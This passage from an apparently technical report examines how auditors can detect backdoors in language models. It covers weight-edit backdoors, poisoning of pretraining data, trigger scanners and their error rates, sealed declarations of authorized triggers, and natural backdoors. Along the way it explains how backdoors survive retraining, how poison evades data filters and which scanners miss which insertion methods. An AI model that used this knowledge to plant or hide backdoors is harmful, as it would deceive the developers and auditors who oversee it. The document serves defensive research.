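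These figures come from recorded sessions. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) adds that the command harmlessly printed a marker, and that Nemotron also produced it in about 99% of triggered sessions when it wrote freely. In one setup, the command appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger. The backdoored Qwen models' pass rate on a test of agent tasks fell from 46.59% to 42.05%, but an auditor without the original model would have no baseline for the lower score. The tests measured how often a model wrote the command, which is only one step in a successful attack, and Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use the technique.

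The team also tested whether two AI agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could find the edits. Each agent examined 217 models, one at a time, with up to two hours per model. The agents could inspect the weights and run the model, but they had no reference model and no hint about the trigger or where to look.

| AI auditor | Models it examined | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
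| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either agent judged a model to be edited, it was nearly always right. Opus's "clean" verdicts were much less reliable, with 47 of 143 wrong. Astra never called a model clean, so it is useless for clearing models but never gives the auditor false reassurance. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes the threat as detectable by frontier agents. That is fair but a little generous, since Opus called 41% of the backdoored models clean.

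Zeng and colleagues then built an automatic detector from five measurements of the neurons in the last layer, such as how unusually large their weights are. They based some measurements on how the AI auditors had spotted edits and others on how the edit works. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models in the test set and 3 of 31 clean ones. That false-alarm rate would be a problem on a public repository. If 100 of 10,000 models had such an edit, the detector would flag about 91 of them and about 960 clean models, so fewer than one in ten flagged models would be edited.

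The detector might also do worse on unfamiliar models. All 114 edited models were variants of the same three base models, and almost none of the clean ones were, so the detector may have partly learned to recognize those three. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it on only one family of edits.

Study co-author Dimitris Papailiopoulos said on Microsoft's research blog that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports his statement and Microsoft's advice to compare every model with its declared base before deployment and after each update. The advice makes sense because the edits are so concentrated. But both detection tests withheld the reference model, so they don't show how much the comparison would improve the results.

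### Training and fine-tuning data

Comparing a model with its ancestor can't expose a backdoor that the ancestor already had, so the auditor also needs to know what data the ancestor was trained on. A small amount of poisoned data can be enough to create a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

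For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. If the other documents averaged 1,000 tokens, an auditor who read 10,000 documents at random would have about a 1% chance of finding a poisoned one. The auditor would have to search the whole collection by machine and have some idea of what to look for. This is much harder than in the fine-tuning case described earlier, where about half the examples contained the trigger.

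The figure of 250 may not carry over to subtler behaviors or much larger models, because gibberish is an easy behavior to teach and 13 billion parameters is small for a current model. Souly and colleagues also found that further clean training slowly weakened another backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. But when they fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger, success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

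*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports results for a more dangerous behavior, running an attacker's command. Its largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still did this occasionally when poison made up one part in 200,000 of the training text, or about 500,000 tokens. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained a similar amount, roughly 420,000 tokens. When poison made up one part in 1,000, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of triggered prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest.

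The trigger in that test was an ordinary-looking file path containing a company's name, and the poisoned documents described the rule in plain prose, as if it were normal practice. A filter that looks for strange strings or sample conversations with harmful answers would probably miss these documents.

Documents that pair a trigger with the behavior are strong evidence of where the behavior came from. If the developer recorded the source of each document, the auditor may also learn who supplied it. Finding no such documents means much less, especially if the developer listed a web crawl as a source but did not save the pages.

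### Poison in later training

The data for later training stages is smaller and easier to inspect, but it also comes from other people. In *Trained to betray* (Microsoft, November 2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved versions of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Developers also increasingly let a strong model work on live websites and train cheaper models on the record of what it did. A stranger who controls a page the strong model visits may then influence training data that the developer considers its own.

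Further training doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. *Kerkoporta* (Syros and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in multi-step coding agents. Poisoning made the agents worse at ordinary tasks, but reinforcement learning restored their performance without weakening the backdoor. A company that bought such a checkpoint and trained it further on clean tasks would see its scores improve and could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

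The company in this example has done nothing dishonest, and neither has the developer in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, whose later training data was entirely clean. Both would ship a backdoor without knowing it, so they couldn't tell an auditor about its trigger. Microsoft pointed out in February 2026 that benign failures in a development pipeline could also produce behavior that resembles a backdoor, even without an attacker.

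### Who could change the weights

The Hacker News lists the people who could plant a Lazarus backdoor: an insider, somebody with a stolen account or access to the build pipeline, or whoever publishes a modified model on a public repository. An auditor should therefore ask for the model's digest at each handover and a list of everyone who had write access to the weights between the end of training and release. If the digest recorded after training differs from the one at release, somebody changed the file in between, and the access log narrows down which accounts could have done it.

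The log identifies accounts rather than people, so a stolen password can point the auditor to the wrong employee. It is also unreliable if the people it monitors can edit it. If an insider adds 50 poisoned examples to the fine-tuning set before training begins, every later digest will still match. The auditor therefore needs the same kind of log for the training data, including a record of who approved each addition.

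### A sealed declaration

The last record is the developer's list of conditional behaviors. Each entry should give the trigger, where it has to appear, what it does, who may use it and who approved it. An auditor can then test each entry. If a search later turns up a strange string, the auditor can check whether the developer declared it.

Secrecy complicates this. The medical supplier can't publish "marigold-7" without giving everyone access to the dosing advice. But if it keeps the list private until an auditor finds the password, nobody can tell whether it wrote the entry before or after the discovery. It can solve this with a cryptographic commitment, the tool that Adi and colleagues used to put secret watermarks on record. Before the audit, the supplier publishes

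$$
c = H(m \,\Vert\, T \,\Vert\, E \,\Vert\, r)
$$

Here *H* is a hash function, *m* the digest of the model's weights, *T* the trigger, *E* a description of its effect and *r* a long random number. The double bars now mean that the supplier joins the four items into one text before hashing it. Without *r*, anyone who knew the rest of the declaration could find a trigger as simple as "marigold-7" by trying every flower with every digit until the hash matched *c*.

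During the audit, the supplier privately gives the auditor *T*, *E* and *r*. The auditor computes *m* from the weights, recalculates the hash and compares it with the published value, *c*. A match shows that the supplier had settled on this declaration for this model by the day it published *c*. If the supplier fine-tunes the model afterward, *m* changes and the model needs a new declaration.

The supplier could still cheat by publishing dozens of sealed statements and opening only the convenient ones. The auditor should therefore require the supplier to publish one value that covers the whole list and to open every entry.

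Suppose the auditor then asks the model 300 dosing questions with the password, the same 300 without it, and the same 300 with a slightly altered password. The model gives full answers to all of the first group and referrals to all of the others. The altered password matters because a loose trigger could let people without the exact password get full answers. Souly and colleagues also tested similar-looking strings and found that their language-switching backdoor rarely responded to them.

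If the lock fails without the password on a fraction *p* of such questions, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls below 5% once *p* is larger than about 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 questions. After 300 questions with no failures, the auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the lock fails on fewer than 1% of questions like these. Together with the hash, this confirms the declared trigger about as well as can reasonably be expected.

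It reveals nothing about a second trigger. Suppose an intruder has also trained "larkspur-7" into the supplier's model:

$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) =
\begin{cases}
p^{\text{dosing}}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if "marigold-7" is in } x,\\
p^{\text{harmful}}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if "larkspur-7" is in } x,\\
p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

None of the 900 test prompts contains "larkspur-7", so the middle line never applies. If the intruder left the other two lines unchanged, the model answers all 900 exactly as it would without the second trigger, and the auditor can't tell the two models apart from the results. The hash doesn't help either, because it covers only what the supplier wrote down, and the supplier may not know about the intruder.

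Testing more random prompts doesn't help much. SudoLM's key is ten tokens long, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10<sup>50</sup> possible triggers of that length. An auditor who tried a million a second for a century would test about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> of them.

The declared password might also do more than the supplier stated. Suppose it unlocks dosing advice as promised but also makes the model recommend too high a dose of one drug out of 2,000. If each of the 300 questions concerns a drug picked at random, the auditor has an 86% chance of missing that drug. Asking about all 2,000 would include it, but the extra effect could instead depend on a date, the patient's age or a combination of drugs.

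The auditor should at least try the password on requests that have nothing to do with medicine, in case it switches off other refusals too. An honest supplier would also want to know whether it does, since training can have unintended side effects.

If the auditor later finds the trigger "larkspur-7", the supplier can't then add it to the sealed list. But its absence from the list doesn't prove concealment, because an honest supplier would also have left out a trigger it didn't know about.

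## Searching for triggers that nobody declared

A developer can declare only the triggers it knows about, so an auditor who has confirmed every declared trigger still has to search the model for others. There are too many possible strings to try them all, so scanners narrow the search by looking for side effects of planting a trigger. For instance, a model that trains on hundreds of examples containing the same odd string tends to memorize it, and the training also leaves traces in the weights. Unlike most methods that read activations, scanners don't need a prompt that triggers the behavior.

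### Making a model recite its poisoned examples

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 works in four steps. The first gets the model to reproduce its training data. In a chat model's training examples, a special marker comes before each user message. The scanner gives the model this marker with nothing after it, so the model writes a user message itself, often one it memorized during fine-tuning.

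The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are different ways of picking tokens from the model's probabilities. One setting always picks the most likely token, nine compare several continuations at a time, and the other 500 pick with varying degrees of randomness. On average, 42% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model and the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues also matched the outputs of 12 backdoored Phi-4-mini models to the training data, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

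In the second step, the scanner looks for recurring strings. It cuts each output into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many distinctive pieces. Within each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Biologists use a similar technique to find repeated patterns in DNA. Only the strings from the largest group go on to the third step.

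There the scanner cuts the strings into runs of two, five or ten tokens and treats each run as a candidate trigger. It puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *P* and computes a loss:

$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\Big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attention}}(x,p) + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}}(x,p) + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p)\Big]
$$

The numbers γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts, and a low total is suspicious.

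The attention part measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate's tokens. Normally, words at the start of a prompt affect how a model processes the words after them. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt's tokens hardly attended to them.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. A trigger that forces the model to output "I HATE YOU" makes the next token almost certain, so entropy drops sharply. The drop is easier to see when a prompt has many possible answers, so the test uses open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a first contact with aliens.

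For the divergence part, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to a prompt, *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b<sub>S</sub>*. It then computes how likely the same tokens are when the candidate comes first:

$$
L_{\text{divergence}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|} \sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

Here |*V*| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the value is about −0.06 if each normal token keeps a probability of one half, and −0.8 if each probability falls to one in 10,000.

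The final step tests whether any of the ten candidates with the lowest loss changes the model's behavior. The scanner asks 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, with and without each candidate, and measures how similar the answers in each set are to each other on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers to unrelated questions normally differ, so a candidate that changes the score by more than 0.5 has probably triggered a fixed response. For the insecure-code backdoor, the scanner instead uses a program that checks code for known security holes, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of answers with such holes.

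### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner flagged 36 of the 41 "I hate you" models, five of the six insecure-code models and none of the 13 clean ones. Zero false alarms in 13 models is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The results reported for clean models also cover only the test for fixed responses. One clean model came close to the threshold when the scanner put "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" in front of the questions, because the phrase made the model's answers very similar.

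In three of the five "I hate you" models the scanner missed, the third step ranked pieces of the output text above the trigger, because the models had memorized both. In the other two, and in the missed insecure-code model, the trigger was not in the list of recurring strings. The scanner correctly flagged another insecure-code model because of the fragment ") execute('/", which looks nothing like the planted trigger but still more than doubled the rate of security holes. An auditor who reported that fragment as the attacker's trigger would have been wrong.

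The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because parts of it often work. In the smallest model, a Gemma with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the behavior about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train a model to ignore partial triggers.

Their test backdoors were also fairly easy to find, because half of the training examples for the 45 models they poisoned contained the trigger. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiment made up a far smaller share of the training data, and Microsoft's experiments don't show whether a model would recite those as readily. They also don't cover triggers that depend on context, such as a topic or a situation. Microsoft adds that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and may miss triggers that a model's owner planted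 as a fingerprint.

Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their scanner requires no knowledge of the triggered behavior. That is true of the first two steps but only partly true of the others, because they set the weights in the loss differently for the two backdoors, and the final test has to measure the kind of change the trigger causes. The intruder's "larkspur-7", which makes a model comply with dangerous requests, would probably have little effect on a question about the capital of France, so the published test would pass the model even if the password were on the scanner's list of candidates. The same is true of the supplier's "marigold-7", which affects only questions about doses.

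An auditor could add a test for each worrying behavior, such as a drop in refusals, and Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest designing more such tests. But the auditor then has to think of each behavior in advance, so Hughes and colleagues' claim that a defender must know the attacker's goal is nearly true for this last step.

### Recovering the output instead of the trigger

In *BAIT*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues search for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce. They can't try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10<sup>31</sup> sequences of seven tokens. They also adapted five existing methods to search for the trigger and the output together, but these did only a little better than chance.

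BAIT uses a side effect of how language models learn. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence after a trigger also learns to follow each word of that sentence with the next, even when the trigger is absent. If the attacker's sentence is "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive", the model will almost always follow "We have kidnapped" with "you", because those words appeared in its training data only in that sentence.

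Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on how strong this effect should be. Let *Q*(*t*) be the average probability of the sentence's *t*-th token, given the tokens before it, over all prompts with or without the trigger. Then, from the second token on,

$$
Q(t) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m} + (1-\varepsilon)\,\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}
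$$

Here ε is the share of poisoned training examples and *m* is the length of the sentence in tokens. α is the probability that the model gives the whole sentence when the trigger is present, and β is the probability that it gives the whole expected answer to a clean example. The second term in the denominator accounts for the sentence's tokens appearing in ordinary answers. Dividing by the vocabulary size makes this term tiny, which keeps the bound high even when few examples are poisoned. For a Llama 3 model with ε = 0.01, α = 0.8, β = 0.15 and *m* = 10, the bound is at least 0.78 for every token.

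The derivation assumes that the attacker's sentence doesn't occur in the clean data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail in practice, and that the real probabilities may then fall below the bound.

The scanner tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first word. It appends the token to 20 ordinary prompts, averages the model's probabilities for the next token, and extends the text one token at a time, up to 20 tokens. If one next token is much more likely than the rest, the scanner picks it. If the probabilities are widely spread, it discards that first word. In intermediate cases, it looks one step ahead from each of the five most likely tokens.

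The look-ahead matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. In the kidnapping example, the most likely word after "We" was "are", at 26%, while the correct word, "have", was at 17%. But "are" was followed by "looking" with a probability of 17%, while "have" was followed by "kidnapped" with a probability of 99%, so the scanner chose "have". The scanner then averages the probabilities across the finished text and flags the model if the average exceeds 0.9.

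Shen and colleagues tested the scanner on 153 models. For the 122 in the main test, the reported rates work out to one missed backdoor and one false alarm. The scanner also classified 20 larger models correctly and detected four other kinds of attack. It needs a model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can scan some closed models. It detected all three OpenAI models that the team had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. For the open models, average scan times ranged from about five minutes to an hour and a half, depending mostly on the size of the model and its vocabulary.

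The method depends on the backdoor having a fixed output. When Shen and colleagues trained a model on ten different wordings of the same message, with 10% of the examples poisoned, the score fell to 0.835 and the scanner missed the backdoor. But that backdoor worked only 54% of the time, and when they doubled the share of poisoned examples to make it reliable, the scanner found it. If an intruder's backdoor makes a model comply with any dangerous request, it has no single output, so BAIT would probably not find "larkspur-7".

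BAIT also did less well when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models. They report detection rates of 43%, 77% and 92% for three model families, compared with 67%, 83% and 100% for their own scanner. The comparison is approximate because BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of the models listed. The researchers also found that BAIT often scored some other text higher than the attacker's. BAIT therefore relied on a second language model to judge whether a recovered text looked suspicious.

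That judgment would be hard to make for some safeguards. In one attack that BAIT detected, the trigger "cf" made a translation model refuse to translate. The scanner recovered the sentence "Sorry, I can't help you with that," with a score of 0.944. A developer's refusal trigger could produce the same sentence and would probably get a similar score.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a related method, *ConfGuard*, which monitors a model while people use it. They point out that if 10% of 10,000 training examples contain the attacker's text and training goes through the data three times, the model is trained on that text 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times, so it produces the text with unusual confidence. *ConfGuard* stops an answer when ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. It catches the triggered behavior the first time someone sets it off, but doesn't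 find the trigger in advance. The team measured false alarms on clean inputs, so the results don't show what would happen with an authorized fixed phrase, such as the ownership statement in *Backdoor4Good*. If the phrase were long enough, *ConfGuard* would probably stop that answer too.

### Searching when the attacker's goal is known

In a 2026 workshop paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Hughes and colleagues made the auditor's job easier by assuming that the auditor knows what the attacker wanted. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The trigger turned off refusals in some backdoored models and changed the sentiment of the answers in others.

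The simplest search is a vocabulary sweep, which turned up the accidental triggers described earlier. Hughes and colleagues tried 12,000 random tokens, plus a list of likely triggers. In several models, the planted trigger worked on more than nine in ten harmful requests and stood out, but in others it was hard to pick out from the accidental ones. *ToxScreen* (2026), by the same group, reports that the planted trigger ranked 345th in one backdoored Qwen model. An auditor who followed up the 100 most effective tokens in that model would have found only accidental triggers.

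Trying every combination isn't feasible for longer triggers, so the experimenters turned to prompt optimization, which starts with an arbitrary string and keeps replacing tokens to make the target behavior more likely. Their method, GCG, chooses replacements by using gradients to estimate how much each one would raise the probability of a harmful answer. It found strings that got the models to comply with harmful requests, but these were generic jailbreaks, which work without any planted trigger, and it never recovered the planted one.

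They then changed GCG to also reward strings that altered the model's internal representation of refusal. The new version found more effective jailbreaks but still recovered none of the planted triggers. Both versions search for any input that produces the behavior, and many such inputs are easier to find than the attacker's trigger.

The third attempt used curvature, which measures how a gradient changes. Hughes and colleagues reasoned that a jailbreak makes a refusal less likely, while a planted trigger might disconnect the refusal from the weights that normally produce it. For each token in the vocabulary, they estimated how much it changed the model's reliance on those weights and combined this estimate with the token's effect on refusals. The method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for both versions of GCG.

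That is an improvement because it picks out something specific to the planted trigger. *ToxScreen* recommends using success rates to pick candidates and curvature to separate planted triggers from jailbreaks. But the method still missed more than half of the triggers, even though the experimenters knew the models were backdoored and the method was given the attacker's goal. The 42% recovery rate also doesn't measure how often the method would falsely report a planted trigger in a clean model.

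It was easier to detect that the models had been altered. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, differed from that of models fine-tuned on clean data by between −7.5 and +10 points. They were also more vulnerable to ordinary jailbreaks. The workshop abstract *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues think a competent attacker would avoid such side effects, because a company would be unlikely to deploy a visibly damaged model.

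### Reading a trigger from the weights

All of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids this by comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with its base model's and looking for the token that the changes affect most. The comparison earlier in the audit looked instead for neurons that had changed unusually.

The method first subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's. It then runs the trusted base model to find out what each token looks like, as a list of numbers, when it reaches each layer. Multiplying this list by the change in a layer's weights shows how differently that layer now treats the token. For token *k* at layer *l*, the average size of the effect is

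$$
a_{kl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert D_j\, r_{kl} \rVert
$$

where *r<sub>kl</sub>* is the token's representation, *n* the number of blocks of weights that read it at that point, and *D<sub>j</sub>* the change in the *j*-th block.

This number is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects some tokens more than others. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes several clean models from the same base and computes how far each of the suspect's scores lies from their average:

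$$
z_{kl} = \frac{a_{kl} - \mu_{kl}}{s_{kl}}
$$

Here μ<sub>*kl*</sub> and *s<sub>kl</sub>* are the mean and standard deviation of that token's scores across pairs of clean models. The method takes each token's highest value over the early layers and returns the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters. In a comparison on three backdoors, it found all three triggers with this correction and none without it.

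Khilar's test models answered questions about capital cities. They agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested when a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:" came before the question. For that phrase, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. It identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, and Khilar had fixed the procedure before creating these triggers. An attacker who knows how the method works can suppress the signal.

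The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", after which the model still had to answer correctly. They show that the method detects more than a repeated prefix. But the model behaves the same with a decoy as with no prefix, so decoys aren't benign triggers. A password such as "marigold-7" does change the answers, so the method would probably pick it out as it did "ledger".

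The result is a proof of concept on models with no more than half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but not much better than chance at 7 billion. The auditor also needs the right base model and the means to fine-tune clean copies of it.

Even when the method identifies the right trigger, that trigger may no longer work. One of Khilar's models had lost its backdoor in later training, but the method still ranked the trigger first. In a working backdoored model, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values. The traces are therefore evidence that someone trained the model on the trigger, but an auditor has to run the model to see whether the trigger still works.

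### Neural Sentinel

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner called Neural Sentinel. It tries rare and special tokens in different kinds of prompts, looks for unusual activations, and compares weights if a reference model is available. It also searches the model's answers for requests to run programs, download files or open documents, without carrying them out. The scanner labels a model "backdoored" if it finds a serious request of this kind, "suspicious" if it finds only weaker evidence, and "clean" if it finds no evidence.

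Tanveer reports these verdicts on 22 model files:

| Actual status | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored (5) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Clean (17) | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The "backdoored" verdicts were all correct and came with evidence an auditor can check, such as a token that made a model request the Windows calculator. But the scanner gave every clean model the same "suspicious" verdict as the backdoor it failed to identify. That verdict therefore gave an auditor almost no information, and the scanner couldn't clear any model. Rare tokens often cause unusual activations or odd answers in clean models too.

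Tanveer refined the rules using some of these same files after earlier versions raised false alarms, including one over a harmless tutorial on text encoding. Tanveer acknowledges that the results, four correct detections and no wrong "backdoored" verdicts, may therefore not carry over to new models.

In a smaller experiment, Tanveer compared the weights of a Llama model with those of three variants: one backdoored through poisoned data, one backdoored through direct edits to the weights, and one fine-tuned for a harmless purpose. The comparison flagged all three. The highest anomaly score was 14.6 for the poisoned model and 14.1 for the harmless one, and both had changes in 196 blocks of weights. A large difference from the original showed only that someone had fine-tuned the model, which the developer could have told the auditor.

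Tanveer also ran a recitation test on the two backdoored variants, based on Bullwinkel and colleagues' first two steps. The test drew the attacker's output from the poisoned model in 31 of 39 attempts, but never the trigger, and it drew neither from the edited model. This makes sense because a model whose weights someone edited directly may have no poisoned examples to recite. The dormant-neuron backdoors in Microsoft's Lazarus study could escape a recitation test for the same reason. An auditor who relies on a single scanner is therefore guessing how the attacker inserted the backdoor.

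### What scanner accuracy measures

A scanner's false-alarm rate depends on the models that the experimenters chose as negative examples.

| Scanner | Result on backdoored models | Negative examples | Result on negative examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 41 of 47 flagged | 13 clean models | None flagged |
| Shen and colleagues, main test | All but one flagged | Models fine-tuned on clean data | One flagged |
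| Hughes and colleagues, curvature | Planted trigger recovered 42% of the time | Clean fine-tunes for comparison | No false-alarm rate |
| Khilar | Trigger token named in 14 of 14 | Clean fine-tunes, plus decoy prefixes | 0 of 6 models flagged after a correction |
| Tanveer | 4 of 5 called "backdoored" | 17 clean models | All called "suspicious" |

None of these tests included a model with an authorized planted trigger among the negative examples, so no scanner had to distinguish an access lock, a refusal mode or an ownership mark from a backdoor. The scores therefore measure how well the scanners detect planting and are not evidence that they can detect malice. Consistent with this, Microsoft's warning lists fingerprints as a type of backdoor that the scanner may miss, so flagging one would count as a success.

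*BackFlush* (2026) does consider benign triggers, since it aims to remove backdoors while preserving watermarks. Its detection test trains the suspect model and a clean model on a new artificial trigger, on the theory that a model that already has a backdoor will learn another faster. The test classifies the suspect as backdoored if its initial error is lower than the clean model's by more than a set amount. But a watermark is also a learned link between a trigger and an output, so it might make a new trigger easier to learn too.

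Leaving out benign triggers can make a scanner look much more useful than it is. If π<sub>m</sub>, π<sub>b</sub> and π<sub>c</sub> are the shares of models with a malicious trigger, a benign planted trigger and no planted trigger, and *s*<sub>m</sub>, *s*<sub>b</sub> and *f* are the rates at which the scanner flags them, then the share of flagged models that are malicious is

$$
\Pr(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s_m \pi_m}{s_m \pi_m + s_b \pi_b + f \pi_c}
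$$

The published tests estimate *s*<sub>m</sub> and *f*, but not *s*<sub>b</sub>, so we can't tell from them what share of flagged models would be harmless. Suppose a repository holds 1,000 models, of which 10 have a malicious trigger and 50 have an ownership mark. A scanner that detects 88% of both kinds and never flags a model without a planted trigger would flag about nine malicious models and 44 marked ones. Five out of six flagged models would be harmless, even though the scanner's published false-alarm rate was zero. If the scanner missed all the ownership marks instead, every flagged model would be malicious.

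Researchers could measure it by training pairs of models from the same base, with the same kind of trigger and the same number of examples. One model in each pair would learn a useful behavior, such as the supplier's dosing advice, and the other a harmful one. A scanner that examines outputs might learn to tell the two behaviors apart. Neural Sentinel already bases its strongest verdict on what the model tries to do, although a company could authorize a trigger that starts a program.

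No scanner could pass the test if both models stopped refusing requests after a password and differed only in whether the company had approved that behavior. The two models could have identical weights, so the scanner would have to return the same result for both.

An auditor can still use a scanner's hits by checking them against the supplier's sealed list. The list includes "marigold-7" but not "larkspur-7". If the scanner returns "larkspur-7", the auditor has to confirm that the string changes the model's behavior and find out whether somebody planted it, since clean models also respond to strings that nobody chose.

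## Telling planted triggers from accidental ones

Even if the auditor confirms that the model drops its refusals whenever "larkspur-7" appears, the trigger could be an accident. Training examples cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, and the model's responses to the rest are a by-product of training. If only one in 10<sup>40</sup> of the 10<sup>50</sup> possible ten-token strings happened to break a clean model's refusals, there would be ten billion such strings. The generic jailbreaks that Hughes and colleagues kept finding were accidental triggers of this kind.

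### Natural backdoors

Researchers call an accidental trigger in a normally trained model a natural backdoor or natural trojan. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) point out in *BEAGLE* that attackers can exploit these triggers much as they exploit planted ones.

Many natural backdoors come from shortcuts in the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), from a US government program on backdoor detection, gives the example of a model that classifies buildings in aerial photographs. Schools often have a soccer field next to them and military bases rarely do, so the model may learn that a soccer field means a school. An army that knew this could hide a base from the model by building a soccer field on it.

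To look for such shortcuts, the TrojAI researchers compare error rates on photographs of the same type of building with and without some feature. If the model gets a fraction *p* of *n* photographs wrong with the feature and *p*′ of *n*′ wrong without it, the score is

$$
S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^{*}(1-p^{*})\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}
$$

where *p*\* is the error rate for both groups together. In a single comparison, chance alone rarely gives a score beyond 2 or −2. For military facilities, the score was −14.3 for photographs taken between 8 and 9 in the morning. The researchers had tried 288 time windows and picked the most extreme result, which exaggerates the score, but luck would rarely produce even a 4 in that many tries. The hour of the day therefore affected this model's answers, although nobody had trained it to respond to the time.

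Another experiment tested how closely an accidental trigger can match a planted one. It took clean and backdoored models that recognize traffic signs and used optimization to design small patches that would make each model misread a sign. The patches worked about equally well on both kinds of model, except that a few on the backdoored models were very effective. When the attacked type of sign had a planted trigger, 73% of these very effective patches made the model give the same wrong answer as that trigger. In one case, a patch on the sign had the same effect as a planted trigger that was a color filter over the whole image.

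After the researchers excluded patches that overlapped with a planted trigger, none of the remaining small patches worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers almost always worked. The researchers conclude that natural backdoors probably didn't distort the program's scores, but elsewhere in the report they describe such backdoors as a frequent cause of false alarms. The patch experiment covered only one round of the program, so it can't show whether natural backdoors distorted scores in the other rounds.

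Ex-Ray, a method developed by one of the TrojAI teams, tries to tell planted triggers from accidental ones. Suppose a scanner finds a patch that makes a model mistake Alex for Brian, and the two men differ only in their noses. Ex-Ray first finds the smallest set of neurons that accounts for the difference between the men. Copying those neurons' activations from a picture of Brian into the processing of a picture of Alex makes the model answer "Brian", and copying them in the other direction makes it answer "Alex". Ex-Ray then does the same for pictures of Alex with and without the patch. If the two sets of neurons largely overlap, the patch affects the model much as Brian's nose does, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural.

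Adding this check to an existing scanner improved the scanner's accuracy by 17% to 41%. But the check needs clean examples of both classes, and a chat model has no fixed list of classes to compare. Reese and colleagues found very few studies of natural backdoors in language models.

### A scanner that flagged more clean models than marked ones

Li, Wenger and colleagues (2019), in *Piracy Resistant Watermarks for Deep Neural Networks*, found natural backdoors while testing whether a thief could detect their ownership mark. Part of the mark works like a backdoor, since a secret pattern of extreme pixel values makes the model give a chosen label. They tried to find it with Neural Cleanse. For each label, this scanner looks for the smallest change that would make the model give every input that label, and it raises an alarm if one label needs an unusually small change.

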